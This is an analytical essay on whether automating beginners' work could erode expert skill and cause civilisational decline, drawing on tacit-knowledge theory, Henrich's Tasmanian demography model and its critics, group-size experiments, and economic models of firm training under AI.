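# Whether losing advanced technical skill could amount to civilisational decline

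## The claim, who makes it, and the terms it needs

Modern societies depend on technical work that few of their members can do, such as designing chips or maintaining a power grid. Some engineers, researchers and essayists fear that a society could eventually run short of these experts if it stops training beginners, and they argue that machines are taking over the simple tasks on which beginners learn. Some of them regard such a shortage as a form of civilisational decline. The fear is older than today's AI systems, though most recent statements of it are about them.

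Software engineering shows how people have usually learned advanced technical skills. *Junior Engineers Tragedy of the Commons*, an essay by an engineer with 25 years in the industry, explains that senior engineers at large companies were too scarce and expensive to write all the code, so juniors wrote much of it under their guidance. A junior whose code had to meet a senior's standards almost inevitably became a senior in time. The training was "mostly a side effect". If the junior left after a couple of years, the company lost some of what it had spent on teaching her, but it still had the code. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in science, where a senior scientist asks a junior colleague to run and interpret a set of simulations, and the junior learns along the way which results deserve a second look.

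Suppose the company gives the junior's coding work to an AI system. It still gets the code, but the junior loses the practice of writing it. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that this separates the present wave of automation from earlier ones. Cash machines and office software often displaced particular tasks but left beginners other ways into the occupation, whereas AI frequently takes over the simpler tasks on which beginners practise while producing useful work.

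### The argument in five steps

Few writers set out the whole argument at once. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. People become experts by doing the lower-tier work of their field.
2. Automation takes that work away from beginners.
3. After a delay, the field has fewer experts, or weaker ones.
4. Society still needs those experts.
5. People find the lost skill hard to regain, so society declines.

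The conclusion depends on all five steps. If each step had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a strong case for one or two steps is not enough to establish the conclusion.

The delay in step 3 makes the argument hard to test. Experts already in post keep working for decades, so a field can stop training people for years without any visible effect. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a paper on AI and the demand for labour, finds that a delayed fall in the number of senior people follows from any model in which entrants later become the senior people. But some economists treat knowledge as a fixed endowment that each worker brings to the job. On that assumption, automating the bottom tier changes who does which task but not the future number of highly knowledgeable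 people, so step 3 depends on step 1.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that a society might reasonably give up the ability to drive in exchange for safety and convenience, but should keep its ability to do science, because somebody has to be able to judge an unexpected result proposed by an AI system. As a precedent, it notes that schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived. The argument assumes that human experts would catch errors that the machines, and other machines checking them, would miss. If that stopped being true, there would have to be another reason to keep human experts, such as a wish to stay in charge.

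### How experts form, and two ways of losing them

Tacit knowledge is the usual explanation for why a field could not simply write its skills down and teach them from books. It is know-how that nobody can fully write down, and that people learn mostly by practice and by working beside someone who has it. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, who was a leading physical chemist before he turned to philosophy, as Ray recounts in *Rethinking Tacit Knowledge*. Polanyi's slogan was that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tradition and Practical Knowledge*, Nyíri (1988) quotes his account of the apprentice, who by watching and copying absorbs even rules "not explicitly known to the master himself". One of Polanyi's examples is a doctor learning to hear a particular abnormality in the heartbeat. Reading a description is no use, so the doctor has to listen repeatedly to patients with and without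 the symptom until the difference is plain.

If the master cannot state the rules, no manual contains them, and they are lost when the last master retires without an apprentice. Nyíri accepts that some knowledge is like this but doubts several of the stock examples. Nyíri sees nothing in cycling, one of Polanyi's favourite examples, that could not in principle be put into words, and learned it by trial and error, without a master. A sailor who cannot explain a knot may only lack the vocabulary, or a picture. Nyíri therefore separates traditions whose content people could put into words, if less conveniently, from traditions whose knowledge is lost when they end. This matters for step 5 because a society can hope to rebuild a skill from documents if somebody was able to write it down. How much of an engineer's skill could be preserved on paper is an empirical question, and the answer probably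 differs by field.

A skill hierarchy is the set of tiers in a field, from routine beginner's work up to problems that only its best practitioners can solve. The training pipeline is the sequence of jobs and tasks through which beginners move up the tiers. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, describe this progression using a model by the brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus. A novice nurse follows a checklist. Advanced beginners start to recognise patterns, and competent performers can choose a plan and use it to decide what to attend to and what to ignore. With more experience, they see what to do intuitively but still deliberate about how to do it. Experts mostly act without deliberating in familiar situations. A few become masters, who experiment and sometimes change the field. People advance through these stages by experiencing real situations. Rousse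 and Scapini compare AI to an elevator that lets a novice skip the stages and arrive at a high floor without knowing what to do there.

Psychologists dispute this picture. Anders Ericsson held that elite skill comes from effortful exercises, designed to improve specific aspects of performance and done under guided feedback. Fernand Gobet attributes it to a large store of learned patterns, which guide a selective search through possible moves. Both accept that experts need practice, but leave open whether that practice has to be a job. If Ericsson is right, much of what juniors do may be rather poor training, and a school with well-chosen exercises might do better. So the claim that experts need long practice is secure, but the rest of the argument requires that they need paid beginner's work, which is much less secure. Rousse and Scapini themselves think that a novice accountant need not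 do every reconciliation by hand, so long as the novice gets enough basic training and a human mentor. They would have organisations create protected posts to provide this.

Automation can also damage the skill of people who have already trained. Skill atrophy is the weakening of a skill through lack of use, while failure to form skill means never acquiring it because the practice that would build it is missing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described both in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control rooms. Experienced operators can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly, in very few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing about the target. Bainbridge warned that atrophy may make an experienced operator inexperienced again after a long spell of only watching an automatic controller. The paper also reported a concern that the automated plants of the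 day relied on the skills of former manual operators, skills "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

Atrophy is easier to put right than a failure to form skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that an examiner can detect atrophy because the same person used to do better, and that resuming practice can in principle restore the skill. A trainee who never learned has no earlier performance to compare against. That trainee also cannot teach the skill to anyone else, so failure to form skill matters more for a claim about whole societies. Atrophy alone could still do serious harm in an emergency.

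### What would count as decline

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter gave the best-known strict definition of collapse in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He says a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". The loss is rapid if it happens within a few decades, and the level is established if the society had been at it, or developing toward it, for more than one or two generations. Tainter therefore excludes the Carolingian Empire, which he considers a failed attempt at empire-building. The signs of collapse include less occupational specialisation, weaker central control, less trade and a smaller territory under one government. He classes slower or milder losses as "weakness and decline".

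Losing a technical skill is not a collapse in Tainter's sense, because he treats collapse as a political process. A state could forget how to build rockets while its courts and tax offices carried on as before. The loss might help cause a collapse, but most versions of the claim describe something more gradual. Samo Burja, whose essay is discussed below, suggests that the Roman economy shrank by roughly 1% a year for two hundred years, though he gives no derivation. At that rate, the economy would lose less than a tenth of its output in any single decade but end the period with only about 13% of the original.

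The line between collapse and slow decline is in any case blurred. *How Civilizations Fall*, a rival theory of collapse, objects that many of Tainter's own examples took longer than a few decades. A 2023 review by Jehn on the site Existential Crunch finds no settled definition among researchers, who nevertheless tend to cite the same historical events. Jehn also notes an argument by Luke Kemp that many ordinary people lived better after the coercive states above them fell. Anyone who predicts decline therefore ought to say what gets worse, and for the loss of skill four measures cover most of what writers have in mind:

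- the society produces less;
- it can no longer maintain or rebuild what it has;
- it stops advancing;
- it loses human control over what it depends on.

A country can lose technical skill while its output grows. If it had excellent automatic factories, it might produce more every year while the number of people able to rebuild one fell to zero. Rousse and Scapini borrow the computer scientist Stuart Russell's image of humans as enfeebled "passengers in a cruise ship run by machines". The passengers may be very comfortable, and the ship may even be getting faster, but they have lost control of it.

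### Blow, Burja and Stetskov

In *Preventing the collapse of civilization*, a talk in Moscow in May 2019 whose transcript appeared in 2021, the game designer Jonathan Blow argues that software is already in decline and that faster hardware has hidden the fact. He says technology degrades unless each generation works to pass on what it knows, and that some knowledge is always lost. He retells a story from Bob Colwell, later Intel's chief microprocessor architect, who once went to Texas Instruments to complain that its chips did not work. The company agreed, and someone there explained that veterans had designed the first generation, but the new designers, straight out of school, "didn't know to ask" how a change in packaging would affect voltage spikes.

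Blow's most careful example concerns game engines, the programs on which developers build games. Many studios used to write their own. Increasingly they use one of two ready-made engines, Unity and Unreal, whose makers had recruited people who learned to write engines at those studios. Blow asks where the two companies will find people to maintain their engines if every studio switches. At some point there would be too few people to build a competing engine, and later, perhaps, too few to maintain the existing ones.

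This is close to the full five-step argument, with convenient tools in place of AI. Blow argues that the tools remove low-level work (step 2) and that fewer people then understand it (step 3). He assumes that people learn to make engines by working on them at a studio (step 1), and does not consider that Unity's owner might train its own staff. He argues briefly that the skill is needed, pointing to how much of civilisation runs on software. He relies on ancient examples, including the disappearance of Bronze Age writing systems, to argue that recovery is difficult.

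His evidence that software has got worse is thin. It includes a list of bugs he ran into over a couple of days, with no comparable list from an earlier decade, and a rough estimate of productivity that divides the visible yearly changes in Twitter or Facebook by the number of engineers. The estimate leaves out everything engineers do to keep such a service running. He is more persuasive on complexity. A brilliant engineer can hold a very complicated system in mind but eventually has to hand it on to somebody, so a society can sustain less complexity than its best people can manage today.

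Samo Burja's *Why Civilizations Collapse*, a 2020 essay in the magazine Palladium, starts from institutions. Burja calls the central difficulty the succession problem, in which a founder or leader has to find a successor and pass on both the position and the ability to use it. Power is easier to pass on than ability, so an heir may take the office without the judgement that made it work, and the institution then repeats its old routines.

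Burja adds a reason why nobody raises the alarm. If an "Institute of Pottery" could no longer train good potters, it would be unlikely to announce this, since institutions very rarely abolish themselves. It could rely on healthier organisations to help it look competent. After a while nobody there might know, because the people able to recognise a good pot would have gone. He thinks that whole fields, including science and philosophy, could be in this condition today.

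The essay doesn't discuss automation, so it doesn't support step 2. Burja argues for a version of step 3 in which failed succession gradually reduces expertise without anyone noticing. He also argues for step 5, that loss of knowledge speeds up the other parts of a collapse and makes them last. He supports step 4 indirectly, by describing how institutions depend on a few others that still work. He mostly assumes that skill passes from person to person through practice. His main concern is the skill of designing and running institutions, and he treats the loss of technical skill as a consequence of losing that.

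A lack of visible symptoms can seem to confirm that a decline is hidden. Burja calls his own hypothesis, that the Industrial Revolution has already stopped, "strikingly hard to defeat", which is partly a weakness. Outsiders can often judge an institution by what it makes. For example, people who buy pots notice when they leak, and Burja himself uses falling lead pollution as a sign of Rome's economic decline. His warning is strongest where nobody outside the institution can assess the product, or where nobody uses the product until an emergency.

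Denis Stetskov, who runs engineering teams in Ukraine, brings AI into the argument in *The West Forgot How to Make Things* (2026), an essay on the site Tech Trenches. He compares programming with weapons manufacture, citing the Stinger missile and a warhead material called Fogbank, both of which the United States struggled to make again after a long gap. He argues that managers in each industry found a cheaper substitute for a capability that had taken decades to build, the peace dividend in arms and AI in software, then let training lapse and enjoyed the savings until a crisis came.

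Stetskov estimates that rebuilding arms production takes three to five years for simple systems and five to ten for complex ones. He thinks a junior programmer needs three to five years to become competent, five to eight to become senior, and ten or more for the most demanding posts. He says that neither money nor AI can shorten this.

Stetskov argues hardest for step 5, that recovery is slow, and the weapons cases are relevant to it. They are much weaker evidence that AI stops programmers from learning, because arms plants lost their skills when orders stopped, whereas companies have kept producing software with AI's help. As evidence that AI removes beginners' work, he cites a survey in which 54% of engineering leaders expected it to reduce junior hiring in the long run. The survey measures expectations rather than actual hiring. He asserts from experience that juniors need to debug and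 make their own mistakes (step 1) and that they turn out weaker without this (step 3). He reports that his last hiring round produced four hires from 2,253 candidates, but this may reflect who applied.

He acknowledges that AI may be good enough in five years that the loss of human expertise will not matter, and that he cannot predict what models will do in 2031. In *The Fogbank Problem*, a response to the essay, Brightmoor (2026) tries to show that experts will still be needed, arguing that AI tools need people to design the systems in which they operate and that those people come out of the same pipeline. The comparison between Fogbank and software is older than generative AI. Microsoft (2016) published a column comparing Fogbank with the effort to fix the year-2000 bug, for which elderly Cobol and Fortran programmers came out of retirement.

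The claim faces several objections that have to be settled with evidence. Beginners may learn as well from exercises, simulators or AI tutors as from routine work. Companies may also keep hiring them. Willison (2026) quotes an industry retreat's report that AI makes juniors "more profitable than they have ever been". A few experts may be enough if they can teach. Societies may be able to recover lost skills quickly when they badly want them, or may no longer need them because machines do the work reliably. The complaint is also ancient. *Learning to code, 1990s vs 2026* quotes the warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would make people forgetful.

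## Anthropology: why complex skills can vanish when fewer people learn them

Polanyi's apprentice learns a skill from one master, but whether a whole society keeps that skill over many generations may also depend on how many people try to learn it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), built a mathematical model of this effect to explain archaeological evidence suggesting that Tasmanians lost useful tools after the sea isolated them. Although everyone in the model has the same ability to learn, complex skills can decay because too few people are learning them.

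The model offers a mechanism for two steps of the argument about decline, though it does not involve automation. It links a fall in the number of learners to weaker experts (step 3), and it gives a reason a lost skill might stay lost even when people keep rediscovering parts of it (step 5).

### How the model works

Henrich gives each person a number, z, for their skill at a task such as making a fishing net. Each generation has N learners, who all copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, and the most common result falls short of it by an amount α (alpha). β (beta) measures how much the copies vary. A learner who misremembers a step or tries a different fibre will usually make a worse net, but occasionally a better one. The next generation then copies the best of these learners, even if that person is less skilled than the previous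 best.

A skill has a large α if it is hard to work out by watching, and a large β if learners make very different mistakes. Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Two properties of this curve produce the result. The best of N people is on average β ln N above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average copy falls short of the master by α − 0.577β, which is slightly less than α because the long tail pulls the average up. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill per generation:

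Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The gain and the loss cancel at a critical number of learners:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

Suppose β is one point on some scale of skill and α is seven points, so α/β = 7. The critical number of learners is then about 616. With 1,000 learners, the best person is on average 6.91 points above the mean, and the average learner who copies them falls 6.42 points short of their skill, so average skill rises by just under half a point per generation. With 500 learners, the best person is on average 6.21 points above the mean, so average skill falls by 0.21 points per generation. At this level of difficulty, only about one copy in 1,100 is better than the best person's work, so a population needs hundreds of learners to have a fair chance of producing one.

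The critical number rises steeply with difficulty, because each extra point of α/β multiplies it by about 2.7. At α/β = 9 it is roughly 4,550. The table applies the formula to both skills and shows the change per generation in units of β.

| Learners (N) | Simpler skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4,000 | +1.9 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | +2.8 | +0.8 |

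If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, people keep improving at the simpler skill, though more slowly, while the harder one decays quickly. Henrich illustrates his model with the same two ratios and says the harder skill improves slowly at 4,000 learners. His formula gives a very small loss at that number, but this doesn't affect the argument. *Demography*, a chapter on simulating the model in the programming language R, uses simulated learners to estimate the critical numbers at about 639 and 4,806, close to the formula's values.

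Taken literally, the formula implies that skill rises or falls forever. Henrich supposes instead that people who cannot sustain a difficult technique settle on an easier one, such as making a plain spear instead of a barbed one. A clever individual might reinvent the barbed spear, but the next generation would copy it badly, and with too few learners it would be lost again. A society could therefore invent the same thing several times without keeping it. To regain the skill and keep it, the society would need more learners, an easier way of learning, or contact with other people who still had it. The Polar Inuit of Greenland recovered the kayak through such contact.

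### What happened in Tasmania

Rising seas flooded the land between Tasmania and Australia some 12,000 to 10,000 years ago. Henrich starts from an estimate that 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. If only men or only women practised a given skill, and children and the old are left out, there would have been about 800 to 1,000 learners. Before the flooding, learners belonged to a much larger network that reached into southern Australia.

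When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds of specialised tools, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net. Mainlanders may have invented some of their tools after the separation, so the difference does not prove that Tasmanians lost anything. Henrich himself writes that the Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed" the missing items.

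The evidence of loss is better for bone tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, but only one for every fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared from the record. Wear on similar tools elsewhere suggests that people had used some of them to make warm clothing. In historical times, Tasmanians draped wallaby skins over their shoulders and spread grease or ochre on exposed skin, while people in southern Australia wore possum-skin cloaks. Fish had once supplied perhaps a fifth of the meat, but fish bones also disappeared from the record by about 3,800 years ago. Stone tools, meanwhile, became finer. The model would predict this mixture of improvement and loss if stone toolmaking were the easier skill to copy.

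Several archaeologists think the Tasmanians simply made sensible choices. Seals and seabirds may have provided more food for the effort than fish did, and grease may have kept people drier than skins did. Henrich replies by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is farther south but has a similar maritime climate and had similar prey. The Fuegians used bows, nets and barbed spears, sewed capes and leggings, and ate a lot of fish. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes it hard to argue that such tools were useless on a cold coast, but it is weaker evidence that the number of learners explains the difference, because the two places differed in other ways.

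One archaeologist suggests that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered, rather than from fishing. Henrich objects that seal bones continue through the later layers, after the fish bones stop, and adds that his argument does not depend on the fish evidence.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) make a more damaging objection in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They say bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make. The maker broke a long bone and rubbed the end on something rough. Long afterwards, Tasmanians were still weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters and making necklaces of pierced shell, all of which seem harder. If a shortage of learners had caused the loss, the harder skills should have disappeared first.

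The two sides even describe the same boats differently. Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy bark canoes among the Tasmanians' achievements, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming beside them. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to the critics in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They left most of the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, but argued that a bone tool has to be judged along with everything people did with it. This is a reasonable point, since sewing a warm garment may be difficult even if making the awl is not, but it depends on clothing that has not survived. The record shows that Tasmanians gave up at least one kind of tool, but not that difficulty decided which tools they gave up.

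### Laboratory tests of group size

Experimenters, unlike archaeologists, can set the number of learners. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes the best-known test, in which Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had 366 male students play a computer game for 15 rounds in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, which earned more but was easier to get wrong. They could then learn from one another's work. The larger groups did better at keeping and improving both skills, although the advantage levelled off between 8 and 16 players.

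There were about a dozen groups of each size. By the last round, 8 of the pairs were making only arrowheads, compared with 5 of the groups of four, 2 of the groups of eight and 1 of the groups of sixteen. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had performed worse. The disagreement is about what to compare the groups with. A group keeps the net if even one member still makes it, so larger groups have an advantage even if their members learn nothing from each other.

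Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a player working alone would have an 80% chance of losing the net and ending up with only arrowheads. If players behaved independently, this would happen to both members of a pair about 64% of the time, but to all sixteen members of a large group only about 3% of the time. The observed numbers were consistent with this. Derex regards the result as support for the theory, because larger groups are supposed to preserve skills by having more people to draw from. That is a fair reading of whether a skill survives in the group, but individual members of larger groups were not clearly better at keeping the net, so the result mainly shows the value of having extra people who know a skill.

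Other experiments let learners choose among several demonstrators. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) used image editing and knot tying, and found that people with access to five demonstrators maintained more skill than people with one. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi gave 80 people jigsaw puzzles. Performance improved over successive generations when each learner had three earlier players to learn from, but not when there was only one.

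Caldwell and Millen (2010) found no such benefit with paper planes. Participants looked at planes built by one, two or three earlier participants before building their own, and the number of planes they saw made no difference to how far theirs flew. One possible flaw was that everybody had the same total time, so people with more planes to study had less time for each. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, corrected this by allowing the same time per plane in a larger experiment with 543 students. The experiment ran for eight generations, each studying the planes of the one before.

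Planes in the chains with one model flew 1.21 metres farther in the last generation than in the first. Those in the chains with two models gained 0.22 metres and those with four lost 0.23 metres, but neither change was statistically significant. The larger groups had started with better planes to copy, so a lack of good examples cannot explain the result. Fay and colleagues found that people with more planes to look at copied them less faithfully, perhaps because they could not hold so much in mind. The researchers point out that Derex's and Muthukrishna's participants knew the scores and could ignore poor work, whereas their own participants had to look at everything.

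Henrich and colleagues suggest that Caldwell and Millen got their result because the task was easy. That may be right, since a skill that one person can easily pick up needs few learners to sustain it. But it does not explain why performance improved when learners had one person to copy and not when they had more. The more useful lesson is that a larger pool of experts helps most when learners can tell who is good, as Henrich's model assumes they can.

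Outside the laboratory, Adrian Bell (2015) studied women in Tonga learning a difficult weaving technique. The learners' skills fitted a Gumbel distribution better than a normal one. Bell's estimates of α and β from the data suggested that the technique could plausibly decay if the instructors were not skilled enough. Tongans had already lost it once, after European contact, and weavers began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen.

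### The dispute over population size

Henrich's model assumes that learners find and copy the most skilled person in the entire population. The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that nobody can do this. Henrich's reply, *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006), agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that it works against his own conclusion. Learners who always copy the most skilled person have the best chance of preserving a skill, so if the skill decays even then, it will decay faster when they choose less well. Henrich challenged Read to relax the assumption and show that the result changed.

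Krist Vaesen took up that challenge in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), which tested several other ways of learning. When learners copied whatever most people did, population size no longer affected skill. When they copied people at random, it mattered only within a certain range. The 2016 paper by Vaesen and colleagues adds that population size does not matter if children learn only from a parent. Henrich's defence therefore does not address the main claim, which is that loss depends on the number of learners. Worse choices of master do make loss more likely, but they can also stop it from depending on how many people are learning.

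Henrich had considered learning from parents in 2004. If a proportion p of learners copy the best person and the rest copy a parent, his formula becomes Δz = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]. Skill then changes more slowly, but the critical number stays the same. Henrich assumed that children who copy a parent lose no skill on average. If they lost as much as learners who copy the best person, the critical number would be higher, possibly much higher, because only some learners would have the benefit of copying the best. In either version, the number of learners still matters as long as some people seek out experts.

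Researchers disagree about whether people in small societies learn mainly from their parents or from the most skilled practitioners, and both sides cite some of the same fieldwork. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies in which people say they learned most skills from a parent. Henrich and colleagues think such answers describe only the first stage of learning. Among the Aka of Central Africa, for example, people reported learning most things from their parents, yet boys and young men learned elephant hunting from great hunters and healing from respected shamans. Henrich and colleagues also list later models, built on quite different assumptions, in which larger or better-connected populations sustain more skill. On this point they have the stronger case, especially for difficult skills, because the best practitioners are much better at these than the average parent.

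Vaesen and colleagues also object that people whose skill declines need not abandon a technology. If a group that used to catch 100 fish a day with nets now catches 90, its members might accept the smaller catch, trade for food or practise more. Henrich and colleagues reply that many tools fail all at once. A bow, for example, is useless to people who have forgotten how to make bowstrings. The answer depends on how tightly the parts of a technology depend on one another. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, built such dependence into a model and found that population size then mattered much less. Henrich and colleagues object that copying errors in that model often left learners with little better than random results, which would erase any benefit of a larger population.

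The broadest evidence comes from comparing real toolkits. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools, and six did not. In four of those six, the only factor that predicted complexity was environmental risk, roughly the danger that food would run short. People who face such risks have good reason to make elaborate and reliable tools. In 40 groups of farmers and herders, however, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that larger populations had more numerous and more complex tools, even after allowing for risk. But larger societies also have more specialists, and neither of the two favourable studies in Vaesen's count controlled for this.

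Henrich and colleagues reply that most of the negative studies measured the wrong population. The model concerns everyone who shares know-how, but a census counts only the people in one community. The studies treated nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, although the Shoshone intermarried and met for yearly rituals. Some counts were also doubtful. One source gives 360 people for the North Foothill Yokuts of California and another gives 3,900. Henrich and colleagues also say that several of the six studies reused much the same data, and that one contained no test.

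These criticisms weaken the negative findings but do not support the theory. They also make the theory harder to test, because researchers can rarely measure how many people shared know-how in the past. Henrich and colleagues accept that climate and economic conditions also matter. The safest reading is that a very small or isolated pool of learners can put a difficult skill at risk, while differences between larger, well-connected populations may have little effect.

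### Learners in a modern profession

In a modern profession, N includes only the people learning the skill from one another. A country of 100 million people might have a few hundred learning to design a particular kind of turbine. If they work for rival firms that guard their methods, each firm's learners may form a separate, smaller pool.

Pottery in the ancient Levant shows how a skill can vanish when only a few specialists know it. According to a study by Valentine Roux that Henrich and colleagues discuss, a handful of potters there twice used an efficient technique called wheel coiling, in the fifth and third millennia BCE. They worked only for an elite, and both times the technique disappeared when upheavals removed their patrons, although many other people still made pots by hand. The technique lasted only once enough potters knew it.

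The model is much less alarming for large professions, because skill depends on the logarithm of N. Halving the number of learners reduces the change in skill by about 0.7β per generation, whether the starting number is 1,000 or a million. If 100,000 people were learning a skill with α/β = 7, again, and nine-tenths of them left, the remaining 10,000 would still improve on their predecessors by 2.8β per generation. The same cut in a trade with 1,000 learners would leave 100, and their skill would fall by 1.8β per generation. So a steep fall in junior hiring could ruin a small speciality within programming without harming the field as a whole. These figures are illustrative, since α/β could be much higher for some modern skills than for others.

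Automation could also make a skill harder to acquire without changing the number of learners. If juniors stay in their jobs but no longer do the work that used to teach them, α rises. With 1,000 learners, raising α/β from 7 to 8 would turn a gain in skill into a loss of about 0.5β per generation, the same effect as cutting the number of learners by 63%. Enrique Ide's economic model of automation concerns a similar weakening of the link between novices and experts. Good teaching has the opposite effect. Henrich and colleagues say formal education, among other things, makes copying more accurate, and *Demography* notes that teaching could greatly reduce both α and the spread.

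A standard curriculum reduces the spread in learners' results by preventing many bad mistakes, but it may also prevent some of the unusual attempts that turn out to be improvements. If teaching halves both the usual loss (α) and the spread (β), the critical number of learners stays the same, though a group below it loses skill half as fast. Teaching lowers the critical number only if it reduces the usual loss by a larger proportion than the spread. Modern professions also improve in ways that depend little on lucky copying, such as planned experiments and simulation, and Henrich's formula leaves these out.

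Specialisation more directly challenges the idea that fewer learners mean weaker experts. Vaesen and colleagues point out that specialists can spend far more time practising than people who have to do everything, so a society may raise its level of skill by having fewer people learn each craft. A hospital might do better with five surgeons who perform an operation every week than with fifty who perform it twice a year. The Levantine potters show the risk of taking this too far, since a small group of specialists can be extremely good and still have nobody to replace them.

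The largest difference between a modern profession and Henrich's Tasmanians is that the profession has written records. In the model, each generation can copy only the one before, so losses accumulate. Engineers with drawings, measurements and surviving machines can go back to the best work of an earlier generation, as the Tongan weavers did with their museum specimen. But records do not capture the tacit part of a skill, and α for that part may be as high as ever.

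## Economic models of automation and the training of experts

Henrich's model leaves out money, but modern beginners usually learn in a job, which lasts only as long as somebody finds it worth paying for. Economists have built several models of what happens when machines take over beginners' work. These are mainly relevant to step 3 of the argument, the claim that automation eventually leaves a field with fewer or weaker experts.

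### How long a shortage takes to appear

Suppose 10 people a year enter a profession, train for 10 years and then work as experts for 30. The profession has 300 experts, and each year 10 qualify and 10 retire. The table shows what happens if entry falls permanently by 20%, and if it stops for 20 years and then returns to 10 a year.

| Year | Experts if entry falls by 20% for good | Experts if entry stops for 20 years |
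|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 10 | 300 | 300 |
| 20 | 280 | 200 |
| 30 | 260 | 100 |
| 40 | 240 | 100 |
| 50 | 240 | 200 |
| 60 | 240 | 300 |

The number of experts does not change for ten years, because people already in training keep qualifying. Even after 20 years, the 20% cut has reduced it by less than 7%. Under the complete halt, 200 experts are still at work when entry resumes in year 20, but their number halves over the next ten years while the newcomers train. The profession does not return to 300 experts until year 60, 40 years after hiring returned to normal.

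The experts also become less experienced. In year 30, each of the 100 remaining experts has at least 20 years' experience. In year 40 there are again 100, but none has more than ten years' experience. The newcomers have had 20 years to learn from the veterans, and after that they have nobody more senior to ask.

This calculation assumes that nobody retires late, qualifies faster or moves in from a related field, any of which would reduce the shortage. It also assumes that society will still need 300 experts. If AI lets one expert do the work of two, 240 is more than enough.

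### Why firms may stop training people they need

Firms that foresaw such a shortage might still not prevent it. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, explains why in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms are reluctant to pay to teach general skills, because a rival can hire the worker once she has them. Professional firms got round this by giving juniors work that earned money while they learned. A law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour.

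Suppose it costs a firm $100,000 to train a junior, who will then be worth $150,000 more than her salary to whoever employs her. If she has an even chance of leaving for a rival, the firm expects to get back only $75,000, so it does not train her, although the two firms would gain $50,000 between them if it did. If her routine work brings in $40,000 during her training, the net cost falls to $60,000 and the firm trains her. If AI does that work instead, the net cost returns to $100,000 and the firm does not train her.

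Every firm would like to hire experts whom somebody else has trained. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) therefore treats professional expertise as a shared resource that firms draw on but underfund. The problem is smaller for skills useful only inside one firm, since rivals have no reason to poach people for them. It is also smaller for an employer so large that most of the people it trains have no other employer to move to.

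A junior could solve the problem by paying for her own training, but she usually has no money and cannot credibly promise to pay later. In *Relational knowledge transfers*, Garicano and Rayo (2017) worked out that the firm then profits most by teaching her slowly while she works in exchange for each further piece of knowledge.

In a simplified version of the model, a fully trained worker produces 100 units a year, and everybody discounts the future at a rate r of 10% a year. The novice works without pay but can leave at any time with what she knows. To keep her, the firm must always make finishing the training worth at least as much to her as leaving. So when t years of training remain, it can have taught her at most enough to produce 100e^(−rt) units a year, where e is about 2.718.

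If the training lasts T years, the firm's discounted profit is 100Te^(−rT). Longer training gives the firm more years of free labour, but the firm has to start the novice at a lower level. Profit is greatest when T = 1/r, which here is ten years. The novice then starts with enough knowledge to produce 100/e, or about 37 units. This is the "1/e rule" in the 2017 paper. The firm could have taught her everything much sooner, so the training is inefficiently long even before AI arrives.

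Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add AI to this bargain. AI can raise the minimum a novice must know to trade work for training, because a novice who produces no more than AI does on its own has nothing to offer. It can also make graduates of the training more productive. They divide a graduate's output by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below e, the expert has less knowledge left to sell and the training gets shorter.

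The next table applies the simplified formula to illustrative cases. Output is in units per year, and profit is the firm's total, discounted to the start of training.

| AI alone | Trained expert, using AI if available | Ratio | Length of training | Profit from one novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no AI | 100 | none | 10 years | 368 |
| 50 | 100 | 2 | 6.9 years | 347 |
| 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 2.2 years | 179 |
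| 80 | 250 | 3.1 | 10 years | 920 |

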